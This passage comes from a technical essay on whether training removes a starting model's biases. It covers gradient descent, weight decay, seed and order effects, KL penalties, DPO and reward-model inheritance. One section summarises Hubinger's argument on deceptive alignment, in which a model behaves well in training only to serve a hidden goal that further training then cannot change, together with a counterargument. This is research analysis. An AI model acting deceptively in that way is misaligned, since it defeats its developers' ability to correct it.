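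Now suppose that some weights w* fit every example exactly. Substituting w* · x for y shows that each step multiplies the error, w − w*, by I − ηH. Here H is the average of the products of features, the same matrix that shows which combinations of weights a set of pairs cannot measure. Let λ be the eigenvalue of H for some eigenvector, or the strength of the data in that direction. Then

error after t steps = (1 − ηλ)^t × error at the start

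The error shrinks as long as λ is positive and ηλ is less than 2. With η = 0.1:

| Strength λ | Steps to halve the error | Error left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | practically none |
| 0.1 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.01 | 693 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 6,900 | 90% |
| 0 | never | 100% |

If training converges, the final weights equal the starting weights plus the smallest correction that fits the data. This correction is a combination of the examples' feature vectors. Any other correction that fits the data would add a component perpendicular to all of them, which would make it longer by Pythagoras's theorem.

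In the length example, when accuracy and length always differ by one unit together, gradient descent reaches the same estimates as the Bayesian learner with equal variances for a and b. The starting point of gradient descent acts like the mean of that learner's prior, so a model that starts at a = 0 and b = 1 never moves. If one pair in 100 differs in length alone, the weakest direction has a strength of 0.005, and about 61% of the error in b remains after 1,000 steps.

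Preference training usually replaces squared error with the logistic loss. Each step still adds only multiples of the feature differences between paired responses, so the directions with zero strength never change. In the other directions, the strengths near the solution are at most a quarter as large, so the error fades more slowly.

A bias fades with more data under Bayesian updating, but with more training under gradient descent. After ten noisy readings of b, the Bayesian learner in the length example keeps 91% of its bias, while gradient descent run to convergence on the same readings keeps none and ends at their average, noise included. But even ten million examples do not help much if the developer takes only 1,000 steps and the strength is 0.001. Collecting more data of the same kind without training for longer leaves the table above unchanged.

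### What weight decay changes

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including those that the data do not affect. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) describe how AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, does this in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. After the gradient update, AdamW subtracts the weight times the learning rate times a decay coefficient, which is 0.1 by default. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that receives no gradient halves in about 6,900 steps. At 0.00001, a more typical rate for fine-tuning, halving takes about 690,000 steps. Decay can therefore erase much of a network's random initial weights during pretraining, yet barely change the weights that a short fine-tuning run inherits from the base model.

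Weight decay also moves weights towards zero, which may not be their true value. If accuracy and length always vary together, and the model starts with weights a = 0 on accuracy and b = 1 on length, decay moves both weights close to 0.5, so half the bias towards length remains however long training continues.

Weight decay during pretraining has a separate effect on later learning. Han and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different decay coefficients, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Coefficients above 0.1 generally gave better results after fine-tuning. For a 1-billion-parameter model that saw 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best reasoning scores after fine-tuning. A developer who picks a base model by its pretraining loss may pick one that adapts less well. The experiments measured task performance and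 did not test whether a bias in values would also fade faster.

### Wide networks and learned features

A neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, but in a very wide network each weight moves so little during training that a linear approximation around the starting point stays accurate. The approximation becomes exact in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small steps, where a matrix called the neural tangent kernel replaces H. The formula for the remaining error then applies to the network's outputs, and any part of the initial function that the data do not affect remains after training.

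Networks of ordinary width differ from this limit. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They did this a million times from different random starts, each time recording the network's answers on 100 test images. About a third of the trained networks gave a set of answers that never appeared in ten million samples from the infinite-width limit.

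The linear analysis fails because real networks learn new features, which changes the strengths during training. This can magnify an early advantage. Suppose a = p² and b = q², gradient descent adjusts p and q, and the data determine only that a + b = 1. Every small step then changes p and q by the same percentage, so the ratio of a to b never changes. Starting from a = 0.0001 and b = 0.01, the model ends with a ≈ 0.01 and b ≈ 0.99, whereas a linear model with the same start would end near 0.5 for each.

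Better data can still correct the model with squared parameters, but slowly. Suppose new pairs measure a and b separately, each with a strength of 1. With η = 0.1, the linear model needs about 70 steps to cut b from 0.99 to 0.001. The squared-parameter model needs about 2,500, because the gradient on q weakens as q shrinks.

### Is training a form of Bayesian sampling?

Some researchers argue that details like these hardly matter in practice because training a network amounts to drawing a random sample from a Bayesian posterior, so the data and the architecture would largely determine the final model. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard version of the method, computes each step from a small random batch of examples, which makes its path noisy. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate first approaches an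 optimum and then bounces around it, and that with suitable settings this bouncing approximates a posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derives that true sampling requires noise that stays constant and has the same size in every direction. A linear model fails this condition in exactly the directions where a bias would persist, because each batch's gradient is a combination of the examples' features and so has no noise in directions where the data have no strength.

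The strongest evidence for the sampling view comes from Mingard and colleagues' experiment with digits. They compared the labellings from their million trained networks with those from a million draws from an approximate Bayesian posterior, which represents random weights that happen to fit the training data. There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images as odd or even, yet just 913 labellings, all found by both methods, covered 97.70% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. The two probabilities for a given labelling typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The results were similar with other optimisers, architectures and data sets. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture's built-in preference for simple functions explains most of how networks generalise, and that the choice of optimiser has a smaller effect.

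I think people often infer too much from this result. The tasks were small, and the test images resembled the training images, so the experiment did not measure behaviour in unfamiliar situations. More importantly, the comparison averages over random starting points. For example, if we draw a linear model's starting weights from a normal prior with equal variances and train it to convergence on noiseless data, the final weights are exact samples from the posterior. Yet every run keeps its own starting values in the directions that the data do not cover. Training can therefore match Bayesian sampling exactly across many runs even though each run retains part of its starting point. This matters to a developer who fine-tunes one particular base model, because they have only one starting point.

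### What each view implies for alignment

The opposing view is that training is path-dependent, meaning that features that form early influence which features form later. If so, a developer can inspect a model halfway through training and expect what they find to last. Early interventions, such as putting safety data into pretraining, could have large effects, and small differences between two laboratories' procedures could lead to models with different values. If path dependence is low, similar procedures should produce similar models, but reassuring results from a check halfway through training could no longer hold by the end.

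In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2022) considers the risk of deceptive alignment under both high and low path dependence. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training only because good behaviour serves some other long-term goal. Under high path dependence, the outcome depends on what the model learns first. A model that acquired exactly the intended goal before it understood its own training would gain nothing from deception. Hubinger considers this order unlikely, since training improves a model's goals and its knowledge of the world at the same time. Under low path dependence, simplicity matters most, and almost any simple long-term goal can motivate deception, whereas the intended goal may be complicated. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but expects training to favour deception in either case.

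Once such a model behaves perfectly in training, its goal no longer affects the loss. Further training of the same kind then does not change the goal, just as it does not change a direction with zero strength. In a comment on the talk, Robert Kirk disputed the preceding step of the argument, saying that a model that understands the intended goal well enough to fake it already represents that goal, and that pursuing it directly may be just as simple as pursuing something else. Neither argument rests on an experiment with deceptive models, but experiments can test the assumption about path dependence.

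### Runs that differ only in their random seed

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared models pretrained on the same collection of text from ten different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was nearly the same for every seed at a given size, apart from two unstable runs of the largest model. The individual answers varied much more. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when all answers match, peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two runs chose the same answer about 62% of the time.

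*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) studies the same models, using KL divergence to compare next-token predictions from different seeds. The models became more alike while they learned how common each word was, then moved apart as they began to use context. From about step 2,000 of 143,000, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. On rare tokens, the models finished further apart than they started, even though their predictions had improved. This fits the linear picture, in which starting values fade most slowly in directions that few examples measure. A value that seldom comes up in training may likewise depend on the seed.

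Changing the seed alters both the initial weights and the data order, so these studies cannot separate their effects. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the weights by copying an image classifier, altering one copy slightly, and training both on identical batches in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies reach different solutions, in the sense that averaging their final weights gave a much higher loss. The same kind of change made 0.5% of the way through training had a far smaller effect. Wider, shallower networks were more stable, though not completely. Pretrained networks were also much more stable than new ones, but for some language models additional pretraining made fine-tuning less stable.

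Comparing random seeds measures how much chance variation matters, but it doesn't test what a deliberate change could do. Nearly all random orders of the training examples might produce similar models while a carefully chosen order produces a different one. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) demonstrates this on a task known for grokking, in which a network first memorises its examples and only much later learns the general rule. Hubinger had cited grokking as evidence of low path dependence, because the network ends up with the right algorithm whatever it did earlier. In the 2026 experiments, the order of the examples alone could determine whether the network generalised, and a structured order removed the delay. It is not yet known whether order has as much influence on a language model trained on varied data.

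### When early training makes later learning harder

Several experiments have suggested that early training can do lasting damage. Alessandro Achille and colleagues trained image classifiers on blurred pictures before switching to sharp ones. If the blurred phase lasted too long, accuracy never fully recovered, which the researchers compared to critical periods in animal development. In 2020 Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams studied warm starting, which means training a network on part of a data set and then continuing on all of it. These networks often generalised worse than networks trained on all the data from scratch, although both fitted the training data. In 2022 Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described a primacy bias in reinforcement learning, in which agents that trained too heavily on their first experiences learned poorly from later ones. Resetting part of the network while keeping the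 stored experiences helped, which suggests that the problem lay in the weights.

A linear model cannot reproduce the harm from warm starting. Training on part of the data moves its weights only in directions the full data set also covers, so continued training reaches the same solution as training from scratch. When warm starting harms a neural network, the early phase must therefore have changed the features the network later used or its ability to learn new ones.

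Researchers call a decline in that ability "loss of plasticity". In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for it in models of 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they tested how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. At first, training on other languages helped the larger models, but eventually every model became slower to learn. The decline began after the first cycle for the smallest model and after the seventh for one with 83 million parameters. Three of the smaller models also declined when trained on a constant mixture of the languages, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

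Extrapolating from these results, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect the decline to begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The changes they observed were typically a few percent or less. A model that learns more slowly needs more steps to lose a given bias, but nothing here suggests that the bias becomes permanent.

### Overtrained models can forget too much

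Longer pretraining does not necessarily make a base model's habits harder to remove. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, that had seen different amounts of text. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on a reasoning test. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

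Springer and colleagues traced the decline to greater sensitivity. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, those with more pretraining lost more of what they had learned. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that overtrained models sit in sharper regions of the loss, where they learn new features and lose old ones more readily. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues class the same finding as a loss of plasticity. A model that easily loses old features might also lose an old bias easily, whereas one that has lost plasticity might keep it. The noise experiment favours the sensitivity explanation, but it measured general language ability, and no experiment has shown whether values are equally fragile.

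How training moves from pretraining to fine-tuning also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares an abrupt switch with two alternatives, changing gradually from one loss to the other and mixing some pretraining examples into fine-tuning. Both alternatives reduced the damage from overtraining with the same base model and instruction data.

Evidence from preference training is weaker. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) compares DPO runs that ended with the same KL penalty coefficient, 0.01. One trained at 0.01 for 200 steps. The other trained at 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200. The second scored lower on logic, −0.12 against +0.29, in an experiment with five seeds. But it also trained for twice as many steps, which could explain the difference.

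### Same data, different history

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) provides a cleaner test. Two networks start with identical weights. One trains on data set A and then B, the other on B and then A, and both finish on C with the same batches, optimiser settings and number of steps. Without this third phase, the networks might differ only because each performs best on the data it saw last. In these experiments, the networks' behaviour became similar during phase C, but their internal representations stayed different. Training lasted for a limited period, so the result does not show that the difference would be permanent.

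To apply the test to the length example, suppose A rewards long answers and B rewards short ones. In C, accuracy and length vary together in 99 of every 100 pairs, and only length varies in the other. For a linear model with η = 0.1, the gap between the two runs in how credit is split between accuracy and length falls to 61% of its initial size after 1,000 steps of training on C and to 0.7% after 10,000. If C contains no length-only pairs, the gap never shrinks. If a network's gap levels off even though C contains many length-only pairs, the network shows path dependence that the linear model cannot explain.

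The developer should repeat each order with several seeds. If the final model is close to a random draw from a posterior that depends on C, two runs with different orders should differ no more, on average, than two with the same order. If early features shape later ones, runs with different orders should differ consistently. With ten runs per order and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the learned value of b, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13.

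Optimisers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients, which carry some of a run's history even if its weights match those of another run. The developer should therefore reset these averages in every run before phase C. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers often don't report such details and have no agreed way to separate the effects of the optimiser, the data order and the weights.

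The other version of the test keeps the data fixed and changes the starting model. Christian and colleagues came close when they compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but those base models differ in architecture as well as pretraining. Comparing two base models with the same architecture but different pretraining data would better isolate the effect of pretraining. In both versions, the developer should also compare the final models on responses unlike the training data, such as answers ten times longer than any in C.

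## Penalties that keep a model close to its starting point

The sixth check also covers the KL penalty, which developers add on purpose during preference optimisation. The penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, which preserves biases as well as useful skills. If training reaches its optimum, a short formula gives the amount of bias that remains. Collecting more comparisons does not reduce the starting model's weight in that formula.

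### The best policy under a KL penalty

Call the model at the start of the stage the reference policy, π₀. It gives each response y a probability π₀(y). Let r(y) be the reward and β the strength of the penalty. (Earlier sections used β for the rationality of raters, which is a separate quantity.) Training searches for the policy π with the highest value of

average reward under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

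Since the KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses from π, the whole expression equals −β times the average of

ln[ π(y) / (π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The values of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so we divide them by their sum, Z, to get a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The expression to maximise then becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act over many steps.

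*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and the new policy is the posterior. For any two responses,

new odds = reference odds × exp(lead in reward / β)

In ordinary Bayesian learning, more comparisons make the prior matter less, but here they only improve the estimate of the reward r. The likelihood remains exp(r/β) regardless of the number of comparisons, and 1/β has the same role as the learning rate η that Grünwald and van Ommen used to down-weight data.

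Suppose a question allows two stances, A and B. The reference policy favours A by 9 to 1, but people prefer B by one unit of reward, so 73% of them choose it in a direct comparison. Training with a penalty weight of β = 1 divides the odds of A by e, so A still leads by 3.3 to 1. With β = 0.25, training divides them by e⁴, or about 55, and B leads by about 6 to 1. The two stances are equally likely when β is about 0.46.

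With 100 comparisons between A and B, the estimated lead in reward has a standard error of about 0.23. At β = 1, the trained model would then usually favour A by between 2 to 1 and 5 to 1. With 10,000 comparisons, the range narrows to between 3.2 and 3.5 to 1. The extra data makes the result more precise, but it is still wrong. The developer would have to lower β as the data accumulated to make the reference policy's influence fade.

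Real training often stops before it reaches this optimum, which also keeps a model near its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often gives nearly the same result as stopping once the model has moved a set distance, and that PPO itself limits the size of each step. A model trained with a weak penalty may therefore keep more of its bias than the formula predicts.

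### How unanimous preferences defeat the penalty in DPO

In place of a separate reward model's score, DPO uses β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt, and fits the Bradley-Terry model to the pairs. If a share p of people choose B over A, the loss is lowest when

change in log odds of B against A = ln(p/(1 − p)) / β

This agrees with the previous formula as long as p is below 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out what happens when everyone chooses B. The implied lead in reward becomes infinite, and the best policy never chooses A, whatever the value of β. In the stance example with β = 1:

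| Share of people who choose B | Odds after training |
|---|---|
| 73% | A leads by 3.3 to 1 |
| 90% | Even |
| 99% | B leads by 11 to 1 |
| 99.9% | B leads by 111 to 1 |
| 100% | The model never chooses A |

When only a few people rate each pair, they often all agree. If 80% of people prefer B, three raters will all choose it about half the time. Many data sets have only one label per pair, which is always unanimous. Conflicting labels on similar pairs can restrain a model, but a large network may fit each label separately.

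Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model gives some protection because developers regularise it, which keeps its scores finite. If B's estimated score stops at 3 above A's, for example, B ends up only 2.2 times as likely as A when β = 1. They also propose a replacement for DPO called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability of winning a comparison instead of an unbounded reward. If the two stances are equally common in the comparisons, even a unanimous preference changes the log odds by only 1/(2β) under IPO. With β = 1, A would still be 5.5 times as likely as B. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes this limit to IPO's squared loss, which penalises moving too far as well as not far enough.

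The DPO exception lets a developer remove an inherited bias even with a strong penalty. But it lets a mistaken label override the penalty just as easily, so the penalty no longer protects against such errors.

### Preference collapse

A similar problem arises when people disagree. Suppose the reference policy is neutral and 60% of people prefer B. The model's odds of choosing B are then 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1, it chooses B 60% of the time, matching the split among people. With β = 0.1, it chooses B 98% of the time, and the minority view almost disappears. Researchers call this preference collapse. Concentrating on B is reasonable if people disagree because some of them misread a question with one right answer, but it misrepresents them if they hold different values.

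The reference policy can make the distortion worse. If it already favours B by 9 to 1, the model chooses B 93% of the time even with β = 1. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reviews several explanations. Xiao and colleagues traced preference collapse to amplification through the KL penalty, and Chakraborty and colleagues found that training on a single reward can make the majority view almost completely dominant.

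Karouzos and colleagues then measured the loss of diversity in 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The version trained to reason step by step kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and the ordinary chat version kept 34%. In the reasoning version, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO removed a further 4%. In the chat version, SFT removed 38% and DPO a further 23%. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the reasoning version lost 78%.

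Most of the loss of diversity came before preference optimisation, so the KL penalty cannot be its main cause in these models. A loss of diversity in meaning is also not the same as a loss of viewpoints. On PRISM, the reasoning model's answers contradicted one another even though their phrasing had converged, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of views or inconsistency.

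### Which stage sets a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence on whether preference optimisation corrects earlier biases. They fine-tuned four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and tracked the stances the models took during training. For supervised fine-tuning they used two data sets, WildChat, with about 256,000 examples from real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, with about 47,000 synthetic examples of following instructions.

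To measure stances, the researchers chose 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of a much larger sample. The measure captures the stance a model expresses but not the reasons for it, so economic and cultural objections to immigration count as the same stance.

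SFT changed stances quickly. On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These differences match the training data. GPT-3.5's answers in WildChat were often neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

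Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference optimisation with two standard data sets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO, which uses no reference model and rewards a response according to its average log probability per token. They conclude that this stage did little to change the stances set by SFT. This fits the results for abortion, where support rose by 0.05 to 0.11 with UltraFeedback, but it fits less well for climate change, where SimPO raised support by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20.

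They attribute the small changes to the small contrast in values within each pair. The preferred and rejected responses usually took nearly the same stance and differed in style or tone. This is the identifiability problem from the third check, and weakening the penalty would not solve it. If neither stance gets a higher reward, the odds between them stay the same whatever the value of β.

Preference data can change a model's values when the paired answers differ, as it did with Olmo 3. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that values related to safety became more prominent during SFT and less prominent during DPO. They predicted much of the change during DPO from the model's internal responses to the preferred and rejected answers, with a rank correlation of 0.74. *Where do LLM values come from*, a longer account of the same project, reports that the final stage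 of reinforcement learning had little effect, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check. The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that SFT fixes a model's values, although Bhatia and colleagues cite a report that SFT drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini.

### Training on pairs that differ in stance

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. They then trained some models with the supporting answer always labeled as preferred, and others with the opposing answer always labeled as preferred. The table shows the average change in the probability of the preferred stance across the 11 topics, for models first trained on WildChat.

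| Method | Llama 3B, support preferred | Llama 3B, opposition preferred | Qwen 4B, support preferred | Qwen 4B, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| SimPO | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

PPO hardly moved these models, SimPO moved them modestly and only towards support, and DPO moved them much further. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strengthens stances the model already favours but only partly shifts the others. The averages fit that description for Qwen but not for Llama. DPO raised the Llama model's probability of opposition by 0.90 on abortion, close to a complete reversal, and by 0.46 on immigration.

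They attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and report that weakening the penalty allowed somewhat larger changes. But the penalty's strength was only 0.05, so at the optimum, a stance that scored one unit of reward higher than the other would have its odds multiplied by about 500 million. Either training must have stopped well short of the optimum, or the reward model must have given the two stances almost equal scores.

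Learning rates are another possible explanation, since DPO's was 20 times as high as that of PPO and SimPO. SimPO has no reference model to keep it close to its starting point, yet it also moved much less than DPO. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of a lower learning rate.

The results for models that had first trained on Alpaca add to the doubt. When opposition was the preferred stance, PPO raised its probability by 0.16 to 0.54, depending on the topic, with an average of 0.36, compared with 0.27 for DPO. However, the paper reports identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models on every topic, so at least one of the two tables is almost certainly wrong. If either table is right, PPO can change stances substantially.

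The DPO loss function in Bhatia and colleagues' paper implies that a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference policy, because halving β doubles the change in log odds needed to fit the same preferences. However, they write that a smaller β keeps the model closer, and that an experiment with different values confirms it. Their drift tables cannot resolve the disagreement, because every DPO run in them used β = 0.1. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which tests training methods on number puzzles, supports the usual reading that a larger β keeps the model closer, since DPO needed a larger β to remain stable and avoid overfitting.

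Notation may be part of the confusion. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) multiplies the KL divergence by 1/β, so a small β means a strong penalty in that paper. Bhatia and colleagues do not use that convention in their equations. A smaller β could also reduce movement in a very short run, because the first DPO updates are proportional to β. However, optimisers such as Adam largely cancel differences in scale. A developer who wants DPO to stay near its reference policy should raise β, then check by measuring the change in stance.

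### Removing a preference that is already there

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the starting preference directly, using survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They used SFT on 11 mixtures of those answers to produce 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ranging from complete agreement with Republicans to almost complete agreement with Democrats. They then trained every version on each of the 11 mixtures.

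A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture made every version agree almost equally with the two groups. DPO on balanced data left the models near their starting preferences, and the more extreme models needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance.

Both results follow from the loss functions. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as it appears in the data, wherever the model started. In DPO, a balanced set of pairs gives both answers equal reward, so the odds stay the same as in the reference model. In the stance example, offsetting the 9 to 1 preference for A would require 90% of the pairs to favour B if β = 1, or 55% if β = 0.1.

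Some versions never reached balance on any mixture in training sequences that included GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model takes one stance 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight answers will contain no example of the other stance, so those groups provide no evidence about the other stance. A strong initial preference can persist because the model rarely generates the answers that would correct it, as described in the fifth check.

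Liu and colleagues found that when the data mixture was unbalanced, SFT was among the methods that most exaggerated the majority view. SFT can therefore replace an old bias with a new one unless the developer knows what balance the data should have.

### How strong should the penalty be?

A weaker penalty increases the influence of the reward and of any errors in it. Suppose the reward model correctly scores stance B one unit higher than stance A but also overrates padded answers by 0.3 units, the size of the raters' bonus in the length example. The reference policy still produces A nine times as often as B, and it produces padded and unpadded answers equally often.

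| Strength of penalty, β | Answers that take stance B | Answers with padding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 95% |

A strong penalty preserves the reference policy's bias and a weak one magnifies the reward model's, so no value of β fixes both. The risk of magnifying the reward model's bias grows if the policy can produce answers unlike those the raters compared, because reward models are least reliable on such answers. Weakening the penalty also doesn't remove the reference policy's bias if the reward model shares it, and Christian and colleagues found that reward models can inherit biases from their base models.

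It is usually better to correct the reference policy first, for example with SFT on balanced data, and then keep a fairly strong penalty. If the reference policy were neutral between A and B, the model would take stance B 73% of the time with β = 1, and only 57% of its answers would be padded. Going without a penalty makes more sense when the reward is hard to exploit. For example, Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage has no KL penalty, and it relies on answers that a program can check.

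To test whether the penalty preserves a bias, a developer can train the same model twice, with penalty weights β and β/2, and measure the log odds of the disputed stance. At the optimum, halving β should double the change in log odds from the reference policy. If it does, collecting more comparisons will not remove the bias, but changing β or the reference policy will. If the log odds barely move in either run, the developer can compare the rewards for responses that differ only in stance. Equal rewards mean the reward model has learned no preference between the stances, so the comparisons may not have contained one. A clear difference means training stopped too early or the model rarely produced the preferred stance.

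## How to measure whether a reward model's bias is fading

The six checks predict whether a bias should fade, but for a large network only an experiment can show how much data that takes. A developer can train reward models from different starting points on the same preferences and see whether the models' scores converge as the amount of data grows.

### The procedure

1. Choose a leaning that a test can measure, such as the difference in score between padded and concise versions of the same answer.
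2. Train reward models from two or more base models on identical data with identical settings, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
3. Save checkpoints throughout each run.
4. Repeat the experiment at several data sizes, for example doubling the data each time.
5. Test every model on prompts unlike those in the training data, where differences that the data did not settle are most likely to appear.
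6. Plot the gap between the models against the amount of data, and fit one curve that falls to zero and another that levels off at a floor.

Raw scores from different reward models are not comparable. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave the same one-word answers to ten public reward models, whose average scores ranged from about −30 to 17, so the researchers compared how each model ranked the answers instead. Measuring bias in more than one way also helps. Of the five reward models that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines in depth, the one with the least biased results on one data set had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

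The fourth step requires a complete run at each data size. A checkpoint taken after 20,000 of 100,000 comparisons differs from a finished model trained on 20,000, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) predicts a model's loss at a given step from all the learning rates used up to that step, so two runs with different schedules can have different losses after the same number of steps.

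Comparing finished models at a single data size shows whether they differ, but not whether the difference shrinks with more data. For example, Fein and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the same training pipeline, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. On questions the models could otherwise get right, the Llama version sided with a user's wrong answer 31% of the time and the Qwen version 24%.

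### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian and colleagues carried out most of this procedure in their 2026 study of inherited values. They used exhaustive token search, a method from the 2025 paper, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3. Because the search covers every possible one-token answer, it finds the highest- and lowest-scoring ones without sampling error.

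The ten public models came from RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models, and had between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. One developer had trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preferences, yet the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama model to variants of "Freedom". Across all ten, base model alone accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently the models ranked tokens. Base model explained little additional variance once the 2025 analysis also took leaderboard position into account, so this was only a first hint that reward models inherit values.

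To test the hint with a measure of values that they had not chosen by looking at the results, Christian and colleagues used two word lists that psychologists had already compiled and validated. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. The team also used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

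On the question about the best thing, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and models built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the question about the worst thing. The reversal is evidence against a simple preference for certain words, which would have shifted the ranks in the same direction on both questions. This control is useful because the 2025 paper had found that reward models tend to give common words higher scores.

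The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. It was also relative, because the ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words, on average, for both groups of models. The averages were five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama models.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If reward models inherit this leaning from their base models, the base models should show it before any reward training. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 nouns from the lists. They found the same pattern, including the reversal, in both the pretrained models and the versions trained to follow instructions.

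A second test ran the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty in reverse. It treated the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities as the reward that would turn one model into the other. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the raw log ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce. The team therefore weighted it by the average probability:

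score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

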